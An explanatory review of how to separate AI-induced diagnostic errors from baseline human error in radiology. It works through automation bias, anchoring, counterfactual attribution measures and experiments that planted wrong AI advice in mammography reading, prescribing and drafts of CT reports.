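# Monitoring AI-induced diagnostic errors separately from ordinary human error in clinical decision support

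## What an AI-induced error is and why a single error rate hides it

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient, for example by warning about a prescription, marking a suspicious area on a scan or suggesting a diagnosis. Some systems built on artificial intelligence (AI) now also draft the clinician's report, which the clinician checks, edits, signs and is responsible for. A mistake in the signed report is a baseline error if the clinician would have made it without the AI. It is an AI-induced error if the clinician would have avoided it alone but made it because of the AI's output. An ordinary error rate counts both kinds together, so it can fall while AI-induced errors are rising.

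Radiology, the specialty that interprets medical images, supplies most of the evidence, because AI drafting has gone furthest there.

### From scan to signed report

A technologist takes the images and checks their quality. A radiologist, a doctor trained to read them, compares the examination with earlier ones and dictates what it shows, ending with a short conclusion called the impression. Speech-recognition software turns the dictation into text, which the radiologist proofreads and signs. The doctor who ordered the scan usually has only this text to go on, as Brady pointed out in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016). In *The practice of radiology needs to change*, Maskell, a past president of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, objects that one person still looks at the images once and issues the definitive report, even though an examination may now include thousands of them.

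AI can enter at almost any of these stages. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, lists image acquisition, triage, worklist ordering, interpretation and reporting. A triage tool changes which scan the radiologist opens first, a detection tool marks the image, and a drafting tool writes text for the report. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes that drafting tools fill in the technique section from the scanner's settings, summarise measurements and suggest an impression from findings the radiologist has confirmed. Drafts would stay editable until sign-off, and each passage would be labelled with its origin, such as a measurement, an earlier report or AI output. Without these labels, anyone counting errors a month later could not tell whether a wrong sentence came from the software or the person.

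Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, call this arrangement a review-and-sign-off workflow. Radiologists have to look at the images before dictating a report, but in this workflow they can read the AI draft first. The AI draft is the text or list of findings the system prepares, and the signed report is the final version. The unaided reading is what the same clinician concludes, or would have concluded, without seeing any AI output.

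### How often radiologists err without AI

The usual estimate is that 3 to 5 percent of radiology reports in daily practice contain an error. Studies that look back at old images find a far higher average error rate, 30 percent. Brady takes both figures from the radiologist Leonard Berlin. Much of the difference comes from the choice of images.

Daily error rates describe an ordinary workload, which mixes normal and abnormal examinations. In one study on Brady's list, two observers read the same emergency X-rays and seriously disagreed on 5 to 9 percent of them, which implied that each observer erred on 3 to 6 percent. Retrospective rates often describe patients who turned out to be ill. Another study reviewed earlier chest X-rays of people later diagnosed with lung cancer and found that radiologists had left a visible lesion unreported in 40 percent. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in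 Radiology* gives an error rate of 33 percent for abnormal films, judged against an expert consensus, and about 4 percent for a typical daily mix. The two rates are consistent if about one film in eight is abnormal and nearly all errors occur on those films, since a third of an eighth is roughly 4 percent.

Reported error rates are higher for complex scans. Maskell puts the rate for CT and MRI at 20 to 30 percent but doesn't name the studies behind it. In a comparable study listed by Brady, specialist neuroradiologists re-read CT and MRI scans that general radiologists had reported, and found major discrepancies in 13 percent and minor ones in 21 percent. But a discrepancy is only a disagreement between two readings. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, which also reviews the human literature, uses "error" only for a reading that is wrong by a proper reference standard. Many so-called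 error rates in radiology are actually discrepancy rates.

Knowing the outcome also changes what reviewers find. When researchers re-read the earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer, they found signs of it in 41 percent of cases before they knew the outcome and in 75 percent afterward. An audit that tells reviewers how the patient fared will probably find more errors than one that doesn't.

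Radiology errors are either missed findings or misinterpreted ones. According to Brady, the radiologist fails to notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect in 60 to 80 percent of errors, and notices it but misjudges what it means in the other 20 to 40 percent. He still put the split at about two-thirds and one-third at the European Congress of Radiology in 2026, according to DI Europe's *Radiology errors in focus* (2026). An AI draft may not affect both kinds equally. It might well reduce misses, because software does not tire, but it could also add misinterpretations by stating a wrong conclusion fluently.

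### Automation bias, anchoring and propagation

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. Automation bias covers errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. Anchoring occurs when a first suggestion influences a clinician's later judgement, even if the clinician changes the wording. Error propagation occurs when a wrong statement or an omission in the AI draft remains in the signed report.

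A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A CT scan shows a 12 mm nodule in the right lung and a small lesion in the liver, and the radiologist would have reported both correctly without AI. The AI draft gives the nodule as 6 mm and describes the liver as normal. The radiologist reads the sentence about the liver and keeps it without scrolling through the liver again. This omission is a form of automation bias, and it lets the draft's error propagate into the final report. The radiologist does measure the nodule, distrusts the 6 mm and settles on 8 mm. This is anchoring, because the draft's figure lowered the radiologist's measurement even though the report doesn't repeat it.

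Anyone with both the draft and the signed report can find propagation by comparing their text, whereas automation bias and anchoring concern a person's judgement. The comparison would catch the liver error and record the nodule as a successful correction. Propagation can also happen without bias, if the radiologist searches the liver conscientiously and still misses the lesion.

Something like propagation existed before AI. In a classification that Brady reproduces, Kim and Mansfield attributed 6 percent of 1,269 errors by radiologists to "satisfaction of report", in which the radiologist relied on an earlier report and repeated its mistake.

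Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured anchoring as a weight. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. If *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final answer, then

*F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*

where *w* is 0 for a person who ignores the advice and 1 for a person who adopts it whole. In the invented case, the radiologist would have said 12, the draft said 6 and the report says 8, so *w* is 4/6, or about 0.67. Across the 560 aided estimates, a regression gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate 0.55. A weight near one half is no fault in itself, since with good independent advice it is roughly what a sensible person would give. The trouble is that the pull weakened but did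 not vanish when the advice was poor.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) suggests that clinicians screen out bad AI-drafted replies to patients' questions. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 among the 1,438 that they discarded. Wrong names and incomplete answers were rarer in the used drafts, but less obvious faults, such as a missing instruction to seek urgent care, were slightly more common. The largest of these increases was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 messages, so it is at most a hint that readers catch wrong statements more easily than missing ones.

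### Three facts about each finding

Whether an error is AI-induced depends on whether the unaided reading, the AI draft and the signed report were each right or wrong, which gives eight combinations.

| Unaided reading | AI draft | Signed report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | No error at any point |
| Right | Right | Wrong | New slip made while editing |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Draft error caught |
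| Right | Wrong | Wrong | AI-induced error |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Baseline error prevented |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Correct draft wrongly rejected |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Draft error caught, and baseline error prevented |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error |

The table works best when applied to one finding at a time, because a single report can contain a shared error about the lung and a prevented one about the liver. The seventh row looks odd but is possible, because a clumsy draft can prompt a second look that the clinician would not otherwise have taken.

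Editing slips are hard to classify. If a radiologist deletes the word "no" from a correct sentence, the mistake is AI-induced on a broad reading, because it would not have occurred without a draft to edit. Editing slips have their own row because the draft's content was right and because dictation also produces slips. Brady cites evidence that speech recognition has a higher error rate than a human typist. A fair comparison is therefore between editing slips and dictation slips.

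The closest published precedent is a matrix in *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025). It classifies cases by the true diagnosis, the clinician's decision with AI, and the decision the same clinician would have made without it. For example, a cancer that the clinician misses with AI but would have found alone is a counterfactual false negative. The matrix doesn't record whether the AI was right. Adding that information would make it possible to distinguish an AI-induced error from an editing slip, and a shared error from a correct AI draft that the clinician discarded.

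A hospital normally can't tell all eight rows apart. Experts can go back to the images and decide whether the draft and the signed report were right, but once the draft is on the screen, nobody observes the unaided reading. The hospital therefore sees only four patterns, each of which mixes two outcomes. If the draft and the report were both wrong, the error may be AI-induced or shared. If both were right, the AI may have prevented an error or made no difference.

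Asking clinicians afterwards what they would have concluded without the AI is a poor substitute for an unaided reading. Lehner and Yeo expect people to believe, confidently and wrongly, that they would not have made the AI's mistake, which would inflate the count of AI-induced errors. Clinicians also cannot forget the AI's draft and read the scan again. A second radiologist could read it without the draft, but radiologists disagree with each other and with themselves. In a study that Brady cites, three specialists at Massachusetts General Hospital re-read abdominal CT scans without seeing the original reports and had major discrepancies with their own earlier readings in 32 percent of them. A hospital that wants the clinician's unaided reading has to arrange for it, for instance by recording it before the draft appears.

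### What the total conceals

A hypothetical radiology department issues 10,000 reports, with at most one error in each. Without AI, its radiologists would make 400 errors. With AI drafts, they avoid 200 of those but make 100 that they would not have made alone, for a total of 400 − 200 + 100 = 300. The error rate falls from 4 to 3 percent, even though a third of the 300 errors are AI-induced.

Other departments could arrive at the same total by different routes (all figures invented):

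| Department | Baseline errors | Prevented | AI-induced | Total in signed reports | Share that is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 200 | 100 | 300 | One third |
| B | 400 | 100 | 0 | 300 | None |
| C | 400 | 250 | 150 | 300 | Half |

The same rows could describe one department over time. If a software update moved it from A to C, the AI would cause 50% more errors, but the monthly error rate would stay the same.

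Measuring the total error rates more precisely does not show how many errors the AI caused. A randomised trial could assign some examinations to AI drafting and others to ordinary dictation, and establish precisely that the error rate is 3 percent with AI and 4 percent with dictation. But each examination would be in only one arm. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) explain in *Counterfactual Harm* that nobody can observe more than one potential outcome for the same individual, so a trial can put bounds on the number of people who end up worse off but cannot give the number itself. In this example, if the AI added *N* errors per 10,000 examinations, it must have prevented 100 + *N*. *N* could be anywhere from 0 to 300, where 300 would mean that the AI prevented every baseline error and that all the remaining errors were new.

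Rosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real experiment. AI reduced the average error in experts' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But the clinical decision depended on whether a sample contained at least 25 percent tumour cells, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing. On that question, the experts switched from their own first answer to the AI's 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. The average error fell even though harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones. The AI probably did not cause all 38 harmful switches, which made up about 7 percent of all aided estimates, because some estimates near the threshold would have crossed it on a second attempt anyway. Nobody repeated the task unaided, so the experiment can't show how many.

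An overall error rate can also hide a change in the type of error. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested software that withholds its doubtful predictions from clinicians deciding whether to treat a patient. It found less harm overall from wrong predictions, but more patients went without treatment they needed. Most of the literature cannot show such shifts. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 39 of the 73 diagnostic studies with quantifiable outcomes used accuracy as their primary measure, which combines all types of error into one figure.

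### Is the total enough?

There is a serious case for ignoring the distinction between AI-induced and ordinary errors. A missed cancer harms the patient just as much if the radiologist would have missed it anyway, and 300 missed cancers are better than 400. Sawant and Stensrud argue that decisions should be based on average outcomes, and that counting the patients who end up worse off can give nonsensical results. Their example compares three options for latent tuberculosis, with outcomes scored from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

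- Without treatment, one patient in six dies and the others keep the latent infection.
- Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with extensive drug resistance.
- Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the others with milder drug resistance.

One rule compares the options in pairs and passes an option if at least as many patients gain as lose. Strong antibiotics pass against no treatment, and weak antibiotics pass against strong ones, but weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. The rule therefore cannot rank the three options, which all have an average score of 3.5. A hospital choosing between two drafting systems and no AI could face the same problem.

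Attribution can also be unfair to a useful system, because people notice the errors it causes and seldom notice the ones it prevents. Lehner and Yeo give the example of Cruise's self-driving taxis in San Francisco. According to a September 2023 report, they had far fewer accidents than human-driven taxis. About a week later, one of them dragged a pedestrian some 20 feet, which a human driver would not have done, and California withdrew the licence. In Lehner and Yeo's hypothetical hospital, reviewers discover 80 percent of the cancers missed because of AI but only 1 percent of those found because of it. A department that counted only AI-induced errors would have the same imbalance in its statistics, so it also needs to count the errors AI prevented.

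The reply starts from the medical duty to do no harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies this duty to software, counting a system as harmful to a patient if the clinician decides worse with it than without it. The paper therefore aims to keep average harm below a limit the user sets, whatever the overall accuracy. This will not persuade people who share Sawant and Stensrud's outlook, and the duty alone probably does not settle the matter.

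The errors AI introduces may fall on different patients from those it helps. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a large study in which AI models for chest X-rays underdiagnosed disease in female and Black patients. Suppose, again with invented figures, that men and women each account for 200 of department A's baseline errors. The AI prevents 150 errors among men and 50 among women, but adds 20 among men and 80 among women. Errors fall from 200 to 70 among men and rise from 200 to 230 among women, while the department reports that total errors fell by a quarter. Separate totals for each sex would expose the problem without any knowledge of unaided readings, but only if the department already suspected which group to look at.

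The strongest reason to count AI-induced errors separately is that their causes and remedies differ from those of human errors. Human misses often come from fatigue, distraction and workload. AI errors often come from a mismatch between the data that trained the system and the data it meets in use, which engineers call distributional shift. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes an eye-scan system that worked on images from one machine but failed on images from another until its developers added a step to normalise them. Baseline errors have been hard to reduce. Brady found similar discrepancy rates across some 60 years of studies, and reports that limits on working hours and interruptions had a negligible effect where researchers tested them. The 100 new errors in department A may therefore be the easiest of the 300 to remove,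 through a software correction or a change in when the draft appears, provided that someone knows they are there.

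## Experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice

In an experiment, researchers can observe clinicians' unaided readings, which are normally unavailable in a hospital. They take cases with known answers, give clinicians wrong AI advice on some of the cases, and count the mistakes. If the clinicians also judge the same or similar cases without advice, the difference between the two error rates estimates the harm the advice did. Some prominent experiments lack that comparison.

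### Wrong advice compared with right advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A simulated AI, which the radiologists believed was a new product, suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

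| Radiologists | Mean experience with mammograms | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias and writes that accuracy "fell" from the first figure to the second. "Fell" is misleading because the two figures come from different mammograms and neither is a baseline. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared reading with the AI to reading without it.

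The gap between the columns therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Suppose the very experienced radiologists would have rated 65 percent of the mammograms correctly on their own (an invented figure). Right suggestions would then have raised their accuracy by about 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20. If they would have rated 80 percent correctly alone, nearly all of the 37-point gap would come from the harm of wrong suggestions. The experiment shows convincingly that wrong advice leads even experienced radiologists to give wrong answers they would otherwise have avoided, but it does not show how many of their errors the advice caused.

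The randomised trial of wrong advice from a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) has the same limitation. As Sánchez describes it, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases. One group could consult the model's unmodified suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, so the course evidently did not protect them fully. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. It also had no group working without the model, so it can't show how many of the mistakes were new.

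In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians used either conventional resources alone or the same resources plus the language model GPT-4. Median scores were 74 percent without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it. This trial allowed a comparison with unaided physicians, but the researchers did not plant any wrong advice. To measure the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice separately, an experiment needs to include both and a condition with no advice.

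### Excess error and the attributable fraction

In an older experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree each prescribed for nine hypothetical patients under three conditions. Every patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, no software checked the prescriptions. For another three, an alert correctly identified the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, the software gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The researchers randomly assigned patients to conditions to even out differences in difficulty.

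Students made an omission error if they failed to detect the dangerous prescription and a commission error if they left out the safe medicine.

| Error, as a share of scenarios | No software | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Commission | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Two simple measures turn these rates into an attribution. If *U* is the error rate without advice and *W* the rate with wrong advice, then

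excess error = *W* − *U*

attributable fraction = (*W* − *U*) / *W*

The excess error is the number of additional errors per 100 cases with wrong advice. The attributable fraction is this excess as a share of all errors made under wrong advice. Epidemiologists use the same fraction to estimate, for example, what share of lung cancers among smokers is due to smoking.

For omissions, the excess error is 77.8 − 49.1 = 28.7 percentage points, and the attributable fraction is 28.7/77.8, or 37 percent. For commissions, the excess is 64.3 − 7.4 = 56.9 points and the fraction is 88 percent. (Lyell and colleagues write "28.7% more" and "56.9% more", but these are differences in points. In relative terms, omissions rose by 58 percent and commissions became almost nine times as common.)

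When the software was wrong, students therefore made more omissions than commissions, but most of the omissions would have happened without it. Unaided students missed nearly half of the dangerous prescriptions, but hardly any of them left out a safe medicine. An auditor who blamed the AI for every error that matched its output would be roughly right about the commissions but wrong about most of the omissions.

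Both measures are minimums, because each danger that a student finds only thanks to a false alarm cancels one AI-induced error in the subtraction. The maximum for omissions is 50.9 per 100 scenarios, because wrong advice can only cause an error in someone who would have been right alone, and only 50.9 percent of unaided students were right about the dangerous medicine. AI therefore induced between 28.7 and 50.9 omissions per 100 scenarios, or 37 to 65 percent of all omissions. For commissions, the range is 88 to 100 percent. These ranges leave out sampling error, but they show how much an unaided arm narrows the estimate of AI-induced errors.

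We can also use the three conditions to calculate how often the software could be wrong before it did more harm than good. If it is wrong in a share *p* of scenarios and the students' behaviour stays the same, the omission rate is 8.3(1 − *p*) + 77.8*p*. That equals the unaided 49.1 percent when *p* is about 0.59, so software that failed in half of all scenarios would still reduce omissions. The same calculation for commissions gives a limit of only about 4 percent, and the true limit may be lower, because the small drop from 7.4 to 5.3 percent with correct alerts could be chance. A hospital that installed this software could therefore see a large fall in total errors while more patients went without medicines they need.

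Another 314 of the students' 1,049 errors were unrelated to the planted dangers or false alarms. Most were slips in copying the prescription, similar to editing slips in a report.

### Mammograms read with and without AI

The most informative recent test on real images is *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking study published in *Radiology* in July. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same images with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas and scored them out of 100. The AI's mistakes were genuine, but the researchers selected cases to make them common. The AI missed a cancer in 14 cases (false negatives) and marked a healthy woman's mammogram in another 14 (false positives).

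For cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it, a relative drop of 45 percent. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes the unaided figure as "32 percent higher", but the difference is 32 percentage points, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports.

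The readers missed 29 percent alone and 61 percent with the AI, so the excess error is 32 points and the attributable fraction is 52 percent. This means the AI induced at least about half of the misses that readers in this group made with it. The estimate is rough because it subtracts one median from another and rests on 14 cases. The readers also always worked unaided first, so practice or memory may have affected the second round, though either would more likely have helped them than hurt them.

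The AI's false positives produced the opposite result. Readers correctly cleared 21 percent of the healthy women without the AI and 39 percent with it (the specificity). Their error rate fell from 79 to 61 percent, an excess of minus 18 points, even though the AI's output was wrong in all of these cases.

The AI's low scores may explain this. The system displayed any mark that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie reproduces a normal mammogram with marks of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious on it without the AI, and only two did with the AI. A reader who was already worried about an area may have found a score of 35 reassuring. If so, the study classified these marks as wrong advice even though they mildly reassured readers.

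The AI may also have made readers less willing to recall women in general. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, which is what Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) found in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* with a system from the same company. Their radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first alone and then with the AI. Sensitivity fell from 81 to 75 percent, while specificity rose from 67 to 86 percent. With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found alone and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23. A cancer missed because the AI made a reader less willing to recall women is still an AI-induced error, but the remedy is to change the system's threshold rather than to warn readers about trusting a clean image.

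Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking data weakly support a more specific explanation. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' rate of fixations (pauses of the gaze) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, which Taib, quoted by Hall, attributes to reduced search effort. A 6 percent drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detected cancers, unless the missing fixations were the ones needed to detect them.

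Researchers can also obtain an unaided reading by recording it moments before the advice appears. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment that did this, led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three phases at least a month apart: alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted the AI's category by one step on 30 percent of the mammograms, an error plausible enough to escape notice.

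Pesapane's team scored two biases on the altered cases:

- **Automation bias** was following wrong advice that had appeared before the radiologist's own decision. It occurred in 65 of 180 readings, or 36.1 percent.
- **Anchoring-related revision bias** was abandoning a correct first reading after seeing wrong advice. It occurred in 61 of 180 readings, or 33.9 percent.

The term "anchoring" is used loosely for the second bias, because the AI's suggestion came after the radiologist's first rating. The bias is close to a direct count of AI-induced errors, since the radiologist was right at first, the AI was wrong and the final answer was wrong, all within one sitting. Radiologists who change a rating straight after seeing advice probably do so because of the advice. In the other studies, which left a gap of weeks, some answers will differ simply because people are inconsistent.

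The 65 readings in the first group are harder to interpret, because some of the radiologists might have chosen the same wrong category without the AI's advice. AuntMinnieEurope reports an unaided accuracy of 86.2 percent, but only for the mammograms with unaltered advice, so that figure can't be used to subtract the errors the radiologists would have made on their own.

The account also recommends that radiologists read each image alone before seeing the AI's output. The experiment offers little evidence that this protects them, since 61 errors in 180 is hardly better than 65. Reading first does provide a record of what the radiologist thought, which an auditor can use later.

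### Experience, explanations and time pressure

Less experienced clinicians seem to be more susceptible, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill a score of two. They were also the group most likely to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. But the experiment had no unaided arm, so it is unclear how much of their 19.8 percent accuracy was due to the AI and how much to inexperience. In Pesapane's experiment, automation bias occurred in 41.7 percent of the junior radiologists' readings and 30.0 percent of the senior ones'. There were only two radiologists at each level, and the difference was seven readings out of 60 per level.

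The tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues supports the same conclusion. More experience was associated with less reliance on the AI, as was more confidence in unaided estimates. Confidence in aided estimates was associated with more reliance, so a clinician's certainty after seeing the AI's output is a poor sign of independent judgement.

A clinician's doubt about the individual case may matter more than years of practice. In a study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists rated their suspicion from 1 to 5 and changed 168 readings from positive to negative once they had the AI. They had given 161 of those mammograms a 3 and only seven a 4 or 5. About a third of the 168 women had cancer. The radiologists changed their minds more often about subtle signs, such as a distortion of the tissue, than about calcifications. Borderline findings like these are a good place to start looking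 for AI-induced misses.

Heatmap explanations appeared to help in Pesapane's experiment. Automation bias fell from 36.1 to 17.8 percent with them, and revision bias from 33.9 to 17.2 percent. The raw counts imply that heatmaps cut the odds of bias by about 60 percent, but the reductions estimated by the adjusted statistical models were smaller, at 44 percent for automation bias and 39 percent for revision bias. The heatmap phase also came last, when the radiologists had already seen the images twice.

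The way the researchers created the errors is a more serious problem. They changed the AI's category, but the heatmap probably still reflected the model's original analysis of the image. If so, the heatmap didn't match the wrong category, and the mismatch could have alerted the radiologists. When a real system is wrong, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may make the error look better supported. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the interface in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also had a heatmap, and wrong suggestions still misled the radiologists. Sánchez is sceptical of explanations generated after the fact, arguing that they can increase trust without helping clinicians tell right output from wrong.

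Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images. The limit did not make experts more likely to replace a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. Their final answers also moved closer to the AI's. An audit that recorded only whether each report was right or wrong would not detect this effect of time pressure.

Lyell and colleagues looked for a related effect, but interrupting the students or giving them eight medicines to prescribe instead of three made no significant difference to either kind of error under wrong alerts. This is weak evidence that workload is harmless. The half-finished order stayed on the screen during an interruption. When the students worked without software, they missed almost as many dangers on the short lists as on the long ones, so the longer task may not have been much harder.

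Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, so the results above do not show that clinicians defer to machines more than to people. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reader of a mammogram was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8 percent against 85.0, because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. A hospital that replaces a human first reader with AI should therefore compare the new errors with those that person's wrong opinions used to cause, as well as with unaided readings.

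### Why the rates do not carry over to a hospital

Disease is far more common in the experiments than in ordinary practice, and this changes how clinicians read cases. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues could measure the effect because all 758 of their mammograms had already gone through routine screening in Stockholm between 2010 and 2013.

| Reading of the same 758 mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
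|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 61% | 98% |
| Test set, half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |

The researchers think their readers gradually realised how common cancer was and became quicker to flag it. In a typical North American screening population, only about 0.4 percent of women have the disease, according to Dr Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), who adds that misses become more frequent as disease becomes rarer. Prevalence may not explain the whole change, because different radiologists did the two readings and those in the experiment had no earlier images or patient histories.

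The unaided error rate in a test set is therefore the wrong baseline for a hospital. Suppose, for illustration, that readers given wrong advice miss 61 percent of cancers in both settings. With the test set's unaided miss rate of 19 percent, the attributable fraction is 42/61, or 69 percent. With routine screening's unaided miss rate of 39 percent, it is 22/61, or 36 percent. In reality, the miss rate with wrong advice would also differ between the settings, and nobody has measured by how much.

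Simulated errors also fall on different cases from real ones. A real AI tends to fail on images that are difficult for people as well, which is why Taib and colleagues' readers, working alone, wrongly flagged 79 percent of the healthy women whom the AI had flagged. Many real AI errors will therefore be shared errors. Researchers who choose where the advice is wrong can place errors on easy images that clinicians would have read correctly, which raises the attributable fraction. But a real system may also make absurd mistakes that any radiologist would catch, unlike the one-step shifts in Pesapane's experiment. Some simulations are even less like practice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports of 15 synthetic cases.

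Rosbach and colleagues' rate of 7 percent can't be compared directly with Pesapane's 36 percent because the denominators differ. The 7 percent is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, while the 36 percent is a share of only the readings with wrong advice.

Wrong advice was also far more common in the experiments than it should be in a hospital. The AI was wrong on 30 percent of the test mammograms in the experiments by Dratsch and colleagues and by Pesapane, and on 47 percent in the one by Taib and colleagues. A simple correction is to multiply the increase in the error rate caused by wrong advice by the share of cases in which a deployed system is wrong. If the system were wrong in 2 percent of cases and wrong advice raised the error rate by 30 percentage points (both figures are invented), its wrong advice would add 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 errors per case,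 or 60 per 10,000 reports.

But the two factors are not independent. Clinicians who see an AI fail every few cases have a reason to check it, whereas those who have seen it succeed for months may stop checking. Lyell and colleagues cite automation research in which people were worse at catching the failures of highly accurate systems. A more accurate AI may therefore mislead people more often when it is wrong, so the experiments could understate the effect of each error while greatly overstating how often errors occur.

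In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, similarly warns that experienced radiologists used to a good system may not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine changes the AI's performance. She suggests that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of images representative of its patients. Such a test would show how often the AI is wrong, but not how often radiologists follow its wrong advice.

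## Draft CT reports with errors planted in them

In the mammography experiments, each piece of wrong advice concerned a single rating or mark. A drafted CT report can contain a dozen or more statements, most of them correct, and the radiologist has to notice the wrong one. Researchers can measure how often radiologists miss such errors by planting them in drafts and checking whether they remain in the signed reports.

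### A pilot study with simulated drafts

For *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) created draft reports for 20 chest CT scans from CT-RATE, a public collection that includes the original reports. They had the language model GPT-4 insert the findings from each original report into a template describing a normal chest. No AI analyzed the images. For half of the scans, they also had GPT-4 plant one to three errors, such as an invented finding or a missing one.

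The three readers were a board-certified radiologist and two residents (doctors training to be radiologists). The researchers divided the scans into two matched sets of ten. Each reader edited AI drafts for one set and normal templates for the other, and which set had the AI drafts varied between readers. Every scan therefore had reports of both kinds, but no reader saw a scan twice. An independent radiologist counted the clinically significant errors in the 59 signed reports left after a recording fault spoiled one.

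The median time from opening a case to signing it was 573 seconds with the template and 435 seconds with a draft, a 24 percent reduction that came mostly from one reader.

| Reader | Median time, template | Median time, AI draft | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 678 s | 356 s | 47% |
| 2 | 354 s | 312 s | 12% |
| 3 | 904 s | 879 s | 3% |

Reader 3's mean time actually rose, from 947 to 1,015 seconds.

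The signed reports contained an average of 0.27 significant errors with drafts (8 errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 with the template (11 in 29). If the errors were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of drafts on the error rate would run from a reduction of about 70 percent to an increase of about 75 percent. The abstract's phrase "maintaining diagnostic accuracy" is therefore too strong. A pilot of this size can show that the procedure is workable and that drafts save some readers time, but it can't rule out a serious increase in errors. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them had co-founded.

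These totals may also conceal errors that the drafts induced, because the findings GPT-4 copied from the original reports probably prevented others.

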